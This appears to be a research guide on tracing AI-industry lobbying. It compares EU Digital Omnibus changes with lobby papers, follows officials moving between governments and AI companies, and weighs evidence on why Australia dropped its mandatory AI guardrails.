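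#### Sensitive data

Google's request on sensitive data closely matches both the proposal and the law. But the groups' heading, "Using your sensitive data to train AI", overstates the change. The law allows companies to use data on matters such as ethnicity or health only to find and correct bias, and only if other data won't do, and they must delete it afterwards. The groups also illustrate the extension to all AI systems with the wrong paragraph, which covers only high-risk ones. The extension is in the next paragraph. Legislators restored the word "strictly", which the Commission had removed, so the final test is tighter than the proposed one.

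#### Loose matches and other lobbyists

Some of the groups' examples on data protection are weaker. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse a person's request to see the data held about them if the person was abusing the right of access. The groups trace this to a paper in which Google asked the German government for a right to refuse requests that would take "disproportionate effort". Both changes would make it easier to refuse requests, but a request can take a lot of effort without being abusive. The German government had itself lobbied for the change, so the researcher would need to find out whether it got the idea from Google.

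Insurers seem to have pushed harder than the tech industry to loosen EU rules on automated decisions. EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. The Commission proposed to loosen this restriction, and Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl write that "mainly insurance sector lobbying" seems to have been decisive. The insurers' association asked the EU to treat the rule as a right that people can use, not as a ban. In the passage the two groups quote on the same subject, CCIA complains only that definitions in three laws overlap and doesn't ask for this change.

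*What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), by The Good Lobby, another campaign group, reports that seven of the eight changes in the comparison align with big technology companies' positions. This does not amount to a preference attainment of 88%, because the groups that made the comparison chose the eight changes to show those companies' influence. To calculate attainment, a researcher would have to start from everything the companies asked for, including requests that were not adopted. The Good Lobby also suggests that the Commission skipped public consultation, but most of the lobby papers in the comparison came from a public consultation.

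DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) described the package as "largely an administrative clean-up" that left the most important rules mostly intact. An association has reason to play down its gains while legislators are still negotiating, but DIGITALEUROPE certainly had unmet demands, and researchers can use its list of missing changes to fill in the "not met" column.

The comparison also has no rows for groups on the other side from industry. In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations, trade unions and other groups described the coming package as an attempt to "covertly dismantle" digital protections, according to Dachwitz's *EU* (2025). If they wanted the AI Act left unchanged, the outcome went against them on delay but mostly in their favour on registration. The joint opinion that the EU's data protection authorities gave legislators in January 2026 would be a sensible place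 to look for the origin of the stricter wording on sensitive data.

Other changes in the final law do not consistently favor industry. The law bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and a provider can break the ban just by failing to take reasonable precautions. It also keeps companies responsible for supporting their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Commission had wanted to pass to governments. But it takes AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and leaves it to machinery law, a substantial change from which manufacturers stand to gain more than Google or Meta.

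### How companies, associations and the Commission replied

Replies from companies and associations can correct a comparison or show which parts nobody disputes. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU* collects responses to the January 2026 report. The centre invited eight companies and associations to comment, but Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond.

DIGITALEUROPE (2026) objected to being treated as a voice for big technology companies. It has 120 corporate members and 43 national associations, each with one vote. It also said its work on the package mainly concerned industries such as machinery, health technology and energy, and accused the campaigners of quoting it selectively. Its objection is a fair warning against attributing an association's position to its most famous members. But the association didn't deny asking for a delay or the end of registration.

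Insurance Europe (2026) replied that it had sought to clarify the rules on automated decisions, not to weaken them. It pointed out that people would still be able to request human intervention and contest decisions. That is compatible with the campaigners' claim, because a change can keep those safeguards and still allow more automated decisions.

In The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules*, CCIA Europe said that it supported "meaningful efforts to simplify EU tech rules". It also denied increasing its meetings with far-right members of the European Parliament, another of the report's subjects. A Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that the Commission "firmly rejects" the allegations and that civil society, small businesses and universities had "equal opportunity to provide input". Officials may still have given some submissions more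 weight than others, and only a comparison that includes all sides could test this.

The European Commission's stated aim was to make the AI Act easier for businesses to implement while keeping its benefits for safety and fundamental rights (*EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026). Legislators gave more specific reasons in the law itself. The technical standards that companies need to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Legislators also wrote that consultations had "revealed the need" for further changes, openly crediting outside input but not any particular company's.

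Those reasons are stronger for some changes than for others. Late standards are a good reason to postpone duties that depend on them, and the Commission might have proposed a delay without any lobbying, although company employees sit on the committees that write the standards, so industry has some part in their lateness. But a company doesn't need a technical standard to enter its system in a database. The Commission argued that ending registration would save companies money, which is also why industry wanted to end it, so the official reason doesn't help to separate the Commission's own thinking from the lobbyists' request.

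## Following staff between government and AI companies

Comparing drafts can show what a company won, but not how it got officials to listen. It may have employed someone they already knew. The revolving door, meaning people moving between government and the companies it regulates, leaves better records than most lobbying. Many governments require former officials to seek advice on new jobs or declare their old ones.

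### Where to find the records

| Jurisdiction | Main records | Who appears in them | Usual limit on lobbying after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Advice letters on new jobs | Former ministers, the most senior officials and advisers | Two years |
| EU | Commission decisions on former commissioners' jobs; yearly reports on senior officials' jobs | Commissioners and senior officials | Two years for commissioners (three for the president), one for senior officials |
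| US (federal) | Financial disclosures; ethics waivers; the "covered position" field in lobbying filings | Senior officials; registered lobbyists | One or two years, depending on the post |
| Australia (federal) | Lobbyist register, which marks former government staff and when they left | Consultants, but not companies' own staff | 18 months for ministers, 12 for their advisers and senior officials, on matters they handled |

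British records are now in several places. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) closed in October 2025, and its older letters are still on its website. Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, Sir Laurie Magnus, and officials to the Civil Service Commission, according to the government's notice, *ACOBA's closure* (2025). The commission handles only directors general and above, plus special advisers and diplomats of similar rank (Civil Service Commission, 2025). Departments decide the vast majority of cases and publish summaries for directors and deputy directors. The commission's site would therefore not have a letter for a deputy director who drafted an AI bill.

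The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026) considered 61 applications between mid-October 2025 and March 2026. Under the three standard conditions, a former minister must never use privileged information, and for two years must not lobby the government for the new employer or advise that employer on government contracts. The Adviser publishes a letter when the person takes up or announces the job, so applications that don't lead to a job usually stay private.

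The rules are weakly enforced. Magnus can write to someone who breaks them, publish the letter and inform the prime minister. Former ministers who broke the rules have faced no sanctions, according to Byline Times (2026). In July, the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended tougher punishments and a public register of serious breaches.

In the US, senior officials file a financial disclosure when they start, every year, and when they leave. It lists their assets, outside positions, and any agreement about a future job. An ethics waiver is written permission to work on a matter despite having a financial interest in it, and it normally describes that interest. Lobbying filings list a lobbyist's former government posts in the "covered position" field, which is often blank after the lobbyist's first filing for a client. US rules mostly limit former officials' contact with former colleagues,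 so a former official can usually advise a company behind the scenes from the first day.

### How to trace a move

1. List the posts that shaped the rule: the minister, the minister's advisers, and the officials who drafted and negotiated it. Someone who starts with a list of known lobbyists will never find the officials who stayed in government or went to work for a charity.

2. Find out who held each post. Staff directories, organisation charts and the names on released briefings all help.

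3. Date each move from an official record. The French ethics authority, HATVP, gives exact dates in its published opinions. For example, HATVP (2026) records that Clara Chappaz, later the minister for AI, held her first government post from 21 September to 23 December 2024.

4. Check the conditions and when they end. In the UK, the two years run from the last day in office, not the first day in the new job.

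5. Search released emails for the person's name, the company's email domain and signs that the two sides know each other.

LinkedIn profiles are useful leads. In March 2025, ACOBA (2025) wrote to a former minister who had announced a new company on their profile before the committee gave its advice. But people write their own profiles, often date jobs only by year, and can forget to update them. A job title such as "government adviser" could mean a full-time job or an unpaid seat on a panel.

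Inconsistent spellings and similar names can also cause mistakes. In emails that Australia's industry department released, OpenAI's head of communications appears as "Chloe Browne" in some places and "Chloe Brown" in another. Anne-Louise Brown, from an outside communications agency, received the same emails. A careless researcher could mistake the two women for one person or miss one of them. Matching the name, employer and dates usually prevents these mistakes.

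An official document may contain a company's own account of someone's career. Amelia Metcalf, a consultant working for OpenAI, gave the Australian minister's office biographies of the people coming to a meeting. Her biography of Sandy Kunvatanagarn, OpenAI's policy head for the Asia-Pacific region, mentions a career as a US diplomat. The biography in a briefing by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet omits this career, so anyone who read only the briefing would not learn that Kunvatanagarn had worked in government.

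### Downing Street and Anthropic

On 24 May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. His chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, attended as an observer. Both men later took jobs at Anthropic.

Booth-Smith joined Anthropic first, in a full-time external affairs post. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his appointment notes that Downing Street had oversight of AI policy, but that he made no decisions specific to Anthropic and had applied for an advertised job. The committee banned him from engaging with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf for two years after he left office, except when the government initiated the contact. A diary entry showing him with a minister would therefore not be enough to prove a breach, because the researcher would also need to know who had asked for the meeting.

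Sunak had a much larger role in AI policy. He led the effort to hold the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, he became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and promised to give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on this job limited him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that didn't conflict with his time as prime minister, and barred him from initiating contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

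The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward, partly because the Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic. That is reassuring about favours to one company, but less so about policies that affected every AI company. The committee accepted that some of Sunak's policies could have benefited Anthropic, and it relied on information from Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office. The letter doesn't show what Sunak has advised since, or whether he kept to the conditions.

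The two-year conditions in the letters have expired. Sunak's ended in July 2026, two years after he left office, and Booth-Smith's ended at about the same time. The ban on using privileged information still applies, and parliamentary rules separately forbid MPs and peers to lobby for pay.

The newer system works in much the same way. Michael Potter, the government's chief digital officer until November 2024, joined the advisory board of UKAI, the trade body that had complained that a few global companies got most of the attention. The Civil Service Commission's *Advisory Board Member, UKAI Trade Organsiation Limited* (2026) barred him from lobbying for UKAI, or initiating contact with government on its behalf, until 5 November 2026. The Cabinet Office told the commission that Potter had never met UKAI in his government job.

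Parliamentary correspondence documents the case of Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser. He accepted a job at Anthropic while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Dame Chi Onwurah, an MP, called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked how he could keep both posts.

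The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), gave the dates in his reply. Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including that he would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. The public heard about the job on 2 September, and Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. McDonald agreed that Clifford would remain as chair until 6 November under further safeguards, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. Officials had agreed the first safeguards weeks before the announcement, although the headline of *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) describes safeguards that "lasted five days".

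McDonald listed the later safeguards in full but only summarised those from August. The original assessment is worth requesting under FOI, since it should show whether officials considered asking Clifford to choose between the jobs. Nothing in the letter suggests that ARIA favoured Anthropic.

### Cédric O and Mistral

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs when the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. He left office on 20 May 2022 (HATVP, 2023) and co-founded Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models, in 2023. He has confirmed both roles under oath to an inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament.

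Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the developers of general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory blames lobbying and describes O as having President Emmanuel Macron's ear, but it doesn't cite a document showing that O changed France's position. France also had its own obvious interest in protecting a promising French company. To separate the effect of O's lobbying from that interest, a researcher would need French position papers from before and after O's contacts with the government.

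For three years after leaving office, French ministers need HATVP's opinion on private-sector jobs. HATVP has published at least five opinions on O. The first, *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), came less than a month after he left office, and the second came in November 2022. The third followed an October 2023 request and concerned Artefact, a data and AI consultancy. Mistral was founded between the second and third opinions. An earlier opinion on O's business plans could have covered his work for Mistral, and HATVP doesn't publish everything, so this gap isn't evidence of a breach. But a researcher should check all the opinions for conditions that applied to Mistral before writing that O was free to lobby.

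O also belonged to France's national committee of AI experts, according to a biography from the PRAIRIE Institute, a French AI research centre. Advising a government through an official committee isn't lobbying, so a lobbying register wouldn't show it. The EU's rules on departing staff didn't apply to O because he had worked for the French government, not an EU institution.

### From Washington to OpenAI and Anthropic

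Tony Samp worked for Senator Martin Heinrich and was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus, a group of senators interested in AI. He now heads the AI policy practice at the law firm DLA Piper. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found from lobbying disclosures that OpenAI was one of the firm's clients.

That proves a link between OpenAI and Samp's firm, but not that Samp lobbied for OpenAI. DLA Piper's filings for OpenAI name the individual lobbyists, and the first filing should also list their former government posts. The Senate's published salary records can show when he left, which matters because senior Senate staff can't lobby the Senate for a year after leaving. His caucus job gave him early knowledge of AI and of the senators who cared about it, but it doesn't show that he wrote any rule that now binds OpenAI.

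Richard Burr, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also works at DLA Piper. Former senators can't lobby Congress for two years after leaving office. Burr left in January 2023, so his ban ended in January 2025. Only the filings can show which clients he has lobbied for.

Some people with a more direct role in AI policy never appear in the lobbying register. The Daily Beast reported that Anthropic hired Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at President Joe Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser. Kelly had also led the US AI Safety Institute, which tested companies' models. Neither has to register unless their work meets the legal definition of lobbying. Their financial disclosures are therefore a better source, especially the final ones, which should list any job they had already accepted.

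OpenAI is also hiring for state politics. Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later worked for Amazon, will oversee its policy work in the Northeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). The region includes New York, which has the RAISE Act. She is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, but post-employment rules don't cover family ties. Her government post ended by January 2017, long before the current debate over AI rules, and any federal cooling-off period expired years ago. Researchers would need to look for her work in state lobbying registers.

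### OpenAI's representatives in Australia

In May 2025, Amelia Metcalf wrote to Peter Good, an official in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), to request a meeting for OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. She congratulated Good on his new role. Good replied the same day that it was good to hear from her, added "Hope Advisory life is treating you well", and proposed that his manager join them. PM&C released the emails along with a biography of Metcalf, who had worked in the public service and as a senior adviser to two communications ministers, Mitch Fifield and Paul Fletcher.

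Metcalf and Good evidently knew each other, but the emails don't show how. Metcalf's old job probably raised no problem under the lobbying rules. Fletcher stopped being a minister in May 2022, so if Metcalf had left the job by then, a 12-month restriction would have ended two years before she wrote to Good. The restriction would also have covered only matters she had dealt with, and the industry department led the government's work on AI. A researcher could check her departure date in the lobbyist register.

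The same release suggests that OpenAI would probably have got a meeting without Metcalf's contacts, though she may have saved the company some time. When officials from the foreign affairs, home affairs and industry departments heard about Kwon's visit, they were keen to arrange a joint meeting. Kwon was also the most senior OpenAI representative to meet Australian officials up to then.

Kate Pounder, who worked on policy for OpenAI, had more contact with ministers' offices. She was the founding chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, an industry group, until February 2024. Her biography says she had earlier spent 15 years in policy jobs in the federal government, at a television network and at another industry group, but it doesn't give dates for each job. She is a better example of someone moving within industry than of an official joining a company she had regulated.

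In FOI 300459, a release from the industry department (DISR), Pounder sent ministers' offices advance notice of OpenAI's announcements and a briefing on child safety. On 1 December 2025, the evening before the National AI Plan was published, a senior adviser to Industry Minister Tim Ayres sent her the plan. This shows a friendly working relationship but not influence over the plan, which was already finished.

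Pounder's email address ended in "c-openai.com", while her colleagues' ended in "openai.com". That could mean she was a contractor, though an email address is poor evidence of someone's legal status. Whether she was a contractor or an employee matters because the Australian register leaves out companies' own employees.

OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who had previously coordinated the Biden administration's programme of support for chip manufacturing, met Ayres on 30 June 2025. Australia's cooling-off rules cover former Australian officials, and the American limits mainly restrict contact with the US government. Someone who leaves one government and lobbies another can therefore fall outside both.

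### Moves into government

People also move from AI companies and their investors into government. David Sacks, a technology investor, served as President Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser. He was a "special government employee", a temporary status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in the US government, notes that he held this status until March 2026, "well over 130 days after his appointment". The time since his appointment doesn't show that he exceeded the limit, which counts only expected workdays. His ethics waivers are more informative because they describe his investments and the White House's reasons for letting him work on AI.

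Several people from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, have also joined the administration, including Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, according to Common Dreams. Under federal ethics law, employees should not work on matters involving clients they represented in the past year, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers pointed out in a letter to 16 inspectors general. In the UK, the quarterly List of Ministers' Interests can include former jobs and shareholdings, but only those that Magnus considers relevant to the minister's work.

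#### Charities and fellowships

Critics see AI safety charities as another way for private money to reach government. The best-documented American case involves the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) uses FOI documents to trace Ben Buchanan's secondment to the Biden White House.

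Buchanan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET and then joined the White House, recruited him. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In 2025, Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls.

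Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that large AI companies were using such staff to influence policy "from the inside" for anti-competitive ends. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents support a narrower claim than Cruz's. They show that Matheny hired someone from the institution he had founded, and that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while the government reimbursed it each month. So taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for his work in the White House. The link to Anthropic runs through a think tank, its funder and the funder's investments, and Anthropic's letter came years after the secondment began. The Examiner accepts that donors often support people who already agree with them. A better test would be to compare what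 Buchanan published before CSET received the money with what he did in government.

Fellowships in which a charity pays the salary raise a stronger concern. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, has placed technology fellows in congressional offices at no cost to the office. This helps members of Congress with small budgets, but the funder affects which kinds of expert are available. Safety charities often want stricter rules than companies do, so these fellowships aren't simply a form of industry influence, but a researcher who records a company's secondments should record them too. For federal agencies, researchers can request the assignment agreement, which gives the dates, the duties and who pays.

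#### The case for hiring from industry

Governments need people who understand AI, and many of those people have worked for AI companies or taken money from AI charities. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. Excluding everyone with such a background would leave officials more dependent on what the companies choose to tell them.

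That is a good reason to hire these people, but not to let them work on everything. An official can test models without deciding on a contract for a former employer. The argument is a weaker defence of moves from government to companies, since a ministry loses expertise when a company hires its staff. The Revolving Door Project concedes that cuts to the US civil service may have pushed out some officials who wanted to stay, but argues that they could have found work elsewhere.

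### Counting the moves

No sound study yet measures how common these moves are in AI policy. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) found 98 senior officials who had gone to the AI industry by 3 August. A later newsletter from the project put the total at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI. The researchers searched for former Biden staff at AI companies and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

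The list is a useful source of names, but it doesn't show how many senior officials left government in total, or how many joined banks, universities or law firms, so it can't be used to calculate the share who moved to the AI industry. It covers one party's administration and includes people who never worked on AI policy. It also defines the industry broadly, including consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups.

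In France, the Observatoire des multinationales, which investigates large companies, counted 528 people who moved between the public and private sectors from January 2022 to January 2025. The names came from a political newsletter and HATVP's published opinions, so moves that neither source covered are missing. The count includes every industry, not just AI. Birhane and colleagues counted news reports of the revolving door, which depend on what journalists choose to cover.

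A good study would start with everyone who held specific posts while a particular rule was being written, such as the officials and legislative staff who worked on the RAISE Act. It would follow all of them for several years, whether or not they joined AI companies, and use official records to date their job changes. It would also need a comparison group, perhaps the people who worked on a banking law over the same period. To assess influence, it would have to test whether companies got more meetings, or more of the changes they asked for, after hiring someone from the group.

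## Judging influence in the case of Australia's withdrawn guardrails

The Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. Between those dates, technology companies and their lobby groups met ministers and officials often, and FOI releases document many of these contacts. There is no final rule to compare with the lobby papers, so a researcher has to work out why the government changed its mind.

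### Tests for a claim of influence

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür describes three ways to study influence. Researchers can compare demands with outcomes, as in preference attainment. They can ask participants who had influence, which is quick, but participants may be mistaken or have a motive to exaggerate. Or they can use process tracing, which means following a decision step by step and checking which explanation best fits the evidence. Process tracing suits the guardrails because they are a single policy with a long trail of documents.

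Five questions help to test a claim that lobbying changed a decision:

1. Did the contact come before the decision?
2. Was the demand specific enough to recognise in the result?
3. Does any record show officials citing it?
4. Would other causes have produced the same outcome?
5. What would the files contain if the claim were false?

Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) explains how much different kinds of evidence can prove. A true claim has to pass a "hoop" test. For example, the claim that a company influenced a decision fails if the company first contacted the government afterwards. Passing the test proves little, since companies with no influence also contact governments before decisions. "Smoking gun" evidence would come close to proving influence, but its absence wouldn't disprove it. An example would be an email in which an adviser explains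 that the minister is dropping a rule because a company asked.

Both kinds of test follow from a simple formula:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

A smoking gun is very unlikely to exist if the claim is false, so finding one sharply raises the odds that the claim is true. A failed hoop test sharply lowers those odds, because a true claim is very unlikely to fail one. Most documents are about equally likely to exist whether the claim is true or false, so they barely change the odds.

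Withheld records make it harder to learn from an unsuccessful search. To use invented numbers, suppose that if lobbying was decisive, there was a 50% chance that an official wrote this down and a 20% chance that the government then released the passage. In that case, a researcher would have a 10% chance of finding it. A researcher who began with even odds that lobbying was decisive and found nothing should lower their estimate from 50% to 47%. If the government had released everything, the same result would lower it to 33%.

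### The timeline

Most of the evidence comes from briefs, emails and calendar entries. Briefs and calendars show planned meetings, which ministers sometimes cancel, but nothing suggests that the meetings below were cancelled.

- **5 September 2024:** Industry minister Ed Husic published a consultation paper on the guardrails and a voluntary standard for businesses, according to the Tech Council of Australia's *TCA Summary*. The Tech Council is the technology industry's main lobby group.
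- **January to May 2025:** Husic said in January that the work was in "the final stages". By 10 May, the government had paused it because the Trump administration was moving in the opposite direction, according to Riley, in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*.
- **13 May 2025:** New ministers took office after an election, and Tim Ayres replaced Husic. On the same day, the industry department's two most senior officials on the subject met the Tech Council's leaders, and the department also met OpenAI.
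- **3 June 2025:** OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, met officials from the prime minister's department. OpenAI had asked for the meeting on 22 May.
- **5 June 2025:** Ayres and the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, met the Tech Council's chair and chief executive for an hour. Ayres had met a senior Google executive earlier that morning, according to calendar entries released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026).
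- **Early August 2025:** The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails. It called for AI laws to be "a last resort", as reported in Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025).
- **Later in August 2025:** Treasurer Jim Chalmers said the government would review gaps in existing rules before considering an AI Act, according to InnovationAus' *News Wrap*.
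- **18 September 2025:** Chalmers met OpenAI. The finance minister, Katy Gallagher, had a meeting with Kwon scheduled for the next day.
- **6 to 27 November 2025:** Ministers' offices edited drafts of the National AI Plan.
- **1 December 2025:** An adviser to Ayres sent advance copies of the finished plan to Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **2 December 2025:** The government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). It confirmed that there would be no mandatory guardrails and argued that existing law was sufficient, as explained by Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*
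- **1 April 2026:** Anthropic and the government signed a memorandum on AI cooperation.
- **July 2026:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and mandatory standards for data centres, with legislation to follow in 2027. The government then published safety priorities that include new rules for automated decisions by federal agencies, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*.

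Some of the original documents have misleading dates. The brief for the 5 June meeting, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Scott Farquhar, Chair of the Tech Council of Australia* (2026), has 5 May in its heading. But an official approved it on 3 June, it mentions the meeting on 13 May, and Ayres was not the industry minister on 5 May. Sue Barrett's opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens*, also puts the ministers' meeting in May, perhaps because of this heading.

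The prime minister's department made a similar mistake, dating its OpenAI brief 3 May, which was election day, instead of 3 June. Time zones can also cause errors. The email with Anthropic's copy of the plan appears to date from 30 November, but its text describes the Tuesday launch as "tomorrow". The timestamp is probably in California time, which would mean the email was sent at 4:24 pm on 1 December in Canberra, a little over an hour before OpenAI got its copy.

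### Did the contacts come first?

The government retreated in three steps: the pause in early 2025, the promise in August to review gaps first, and the final decision in December. A contact could have influenced only the steps that came after it.

| Contact | Pause | Gap review first | Final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Council meetings, January–March 2025 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI and the prime minister's department, 3 June | Too late | Possible | Possible |
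| Tech Council and ministers, 5 June | Too late | Possible | Possible |
| Anthropic and Charlton, 11 August | Too late | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI and Chalmers, 18 September | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| OpenAI and Charlton's office, 17 November | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| Advance copies of the plan, 1 December | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The Tech Council is the only organisation in the table that passes this hoop test for all three steps. It took part in four meetings with ministers or officials in early 2025, including a ministerial roundtable it chaired on 7 March. The meetings' listed subjects were AI skills, data centres and similar topics, so the records prove that the council had access but not that anyone discussed the guardrails. OpenAI hadn't taken part in the ministerial consultations on AI before the election, according to the brief released by PM&C.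 If the early pause was the real decision, OpenAI probably had little to do with it.

The pause doesn't seem to have settled the matter, however. In the Tech Council brief, officials told Ayres in June that the government was still "considering its approach" to high-risk AI, so later meetings could have influenced the decision.

The 17 November meeting took place the day after a minister's office returned edits to the plan. Charlton's chief of staff arranged it with Kate Pounder, who represented OpenAI, and copied in Simon Writer, an official who was also receiving drafts of the plan. But the emails don't show whether the meeting was about the plan, and the DISR release withholds many pages of related material. The meeting is at least as likely to have been about a large Australian announcement that OpenAI was preparing for early December.

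The advance copies fail the test completely, since the plan was already finished.

### Did the government do what the companies asked?

The closest match is between the Tech Council's position and the August announcement. In the June brief, officials wrote that the council and other business groups expected the government to identify gaps in current regulation before considering reform. Chalmers adopted that sequence in August.

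Officials had warned Ayres about the request, writing in the brief, "This argument is a tactic to delay consideration of regulatory reform." They described existing law as a confusing "patchwork" that left consumers and courts to deal with harm afterward. InnovationAus noted that the August review seemed to continue two years of similar work under Husic, which makes the officials' warning look reasonable.

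This is good evidence that the council got what it wanted, but the Productivity Commission had publicly recommended the same thing earlier that month, urging the government to pause the guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps. We can't tell from the match whether Chalmers followed the council, the commission or both. The commission might also have taken the idea from industry, and the submissions it published could help establish whether it did.

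The evidence for a demand from OpenAI is much weaker. Before the 3 June meeting, officials predicted that Kwon "may characterise" the guardrails as a possible barrier to investment. They had reason to expect this, since OpenAI had supported deregulation in the US and criticised the EU's AI Act, but their prediction doesn't show what anyone said at the meeting.

OpenAI's main policy paper for Australia, published around the end of June, contained a ten-point plan. Officials' summary covers training, tax incentives, data centres, energy and government purchasing, among other things. Dropping the guardrails isn't one of the ten points. The paper also called for "clearer, common-sense rules", which could describe either strong or weak regulation.

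The brief for Chalmers's September meeting has a similar gap. According to Treasury (2025), OpenAI had asked officials in June for clearer plans on digital infrastructure, skills and priority uses of AI. A passage on regulation begins with the point that investors and businesses want "regulatory clarity", but most of the rest is redacted. Clarity could mean either passing the guardrails quickly or abandoning them. The released parts of the Department of Finance's *Open AI Chief Strategy Officer*, the brief for Gallagher's meeting, don't mention the guardrails either.

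Other companies also lobbied on AI rules. Panichi (2025) reports in *Copyright laws on AI training should boost innovation, Google told Australian government* that Google used its first letter to the new attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, to argue about AI regulation, privacy and copyright. Barrett writes that DIGI, a lobby group whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, argued publicly that existing regulation was sufficient. DIGI's argument is closer to the government's final position than anything in the released OpenAI documents.

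### Does any record show officials giving in?

No released document shows an official or minister citing a company's request as a reason to drop the guardrails. The same FOI releases do contain nearly conclusive evidence of industry influence on a different decision.

On 6 February 2026, Charlton's chief of staff emailed Anthropic about the draft memorandum. She wrote that the government had "accepted your changes with only two minor exceptions", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. She also asked for the company's views on an additional clause. The email proves that Anthropic influenced the text, but that influence is unremarkable because both sides had to sign the memorandum and it has no legal force.

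The email shows that advisers sometimes put such things in writing. But discussion about abandoning a major policy would mostly take place in cabinet papers and private conversations, so the lack of a similar email about the guardrails is only weak evidence that lobbying didn't matter.

The signed memorandum states that it gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in "regulatory decisions" (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). Researchers can check future decisions against this commitment, but it provides no evidence about the guardrails, which the government had dropped four months earlier.

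#### Records that are missing

Some meetings may have left no official record of what anyone said, though somebody may still have taken notes. Charlton's office filled in a request form for each brief it wanted. For a meeting with Amazon Web Services on 28 October 2025, it entered "N" beside both "Record of Meeting" and departmental representation. For a roundtable with Tech Council members on 21 November, it asked for an official to attend but again entered "N" for a record. Both forms are in a release that includes the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Data Centres x Energy Roundtable with Tech Council members*.

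The exemptions also bias what the public sees of the records that exist. They mainly protect companies' confidential information and officials' opinions, where evidence of influence would be. Invitations, biographies and travel arrangements are much more likely to be released. As with the redacted Anthropic briefing, the remaining text makes the relationship look more routine than it may have been.

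Another bias works in the opposite direction, because people send FOI requests about OpenAI and Anthropic when they already suspect those companies of having influence. Few would think to request records of Ayres's meetings with insurers or hospitals about high-risk AI. The calendar release contains only selected entries, mostly about technology, so it can't show what share of Ayres's time went to the industry.

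The drafts of the National AI Plan show how much the wording of a request matters. In the version released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, almost all the visible policy text is about workers and unions. Officials removed most of the rest under section 22, which covers irrelevant material, so the requester probably asked only about those subjects. A reader who missed this might conclude that ministers spent November arguing about unions. The drafts could contain several versions of the section on regulation, but we can't tell from this release.

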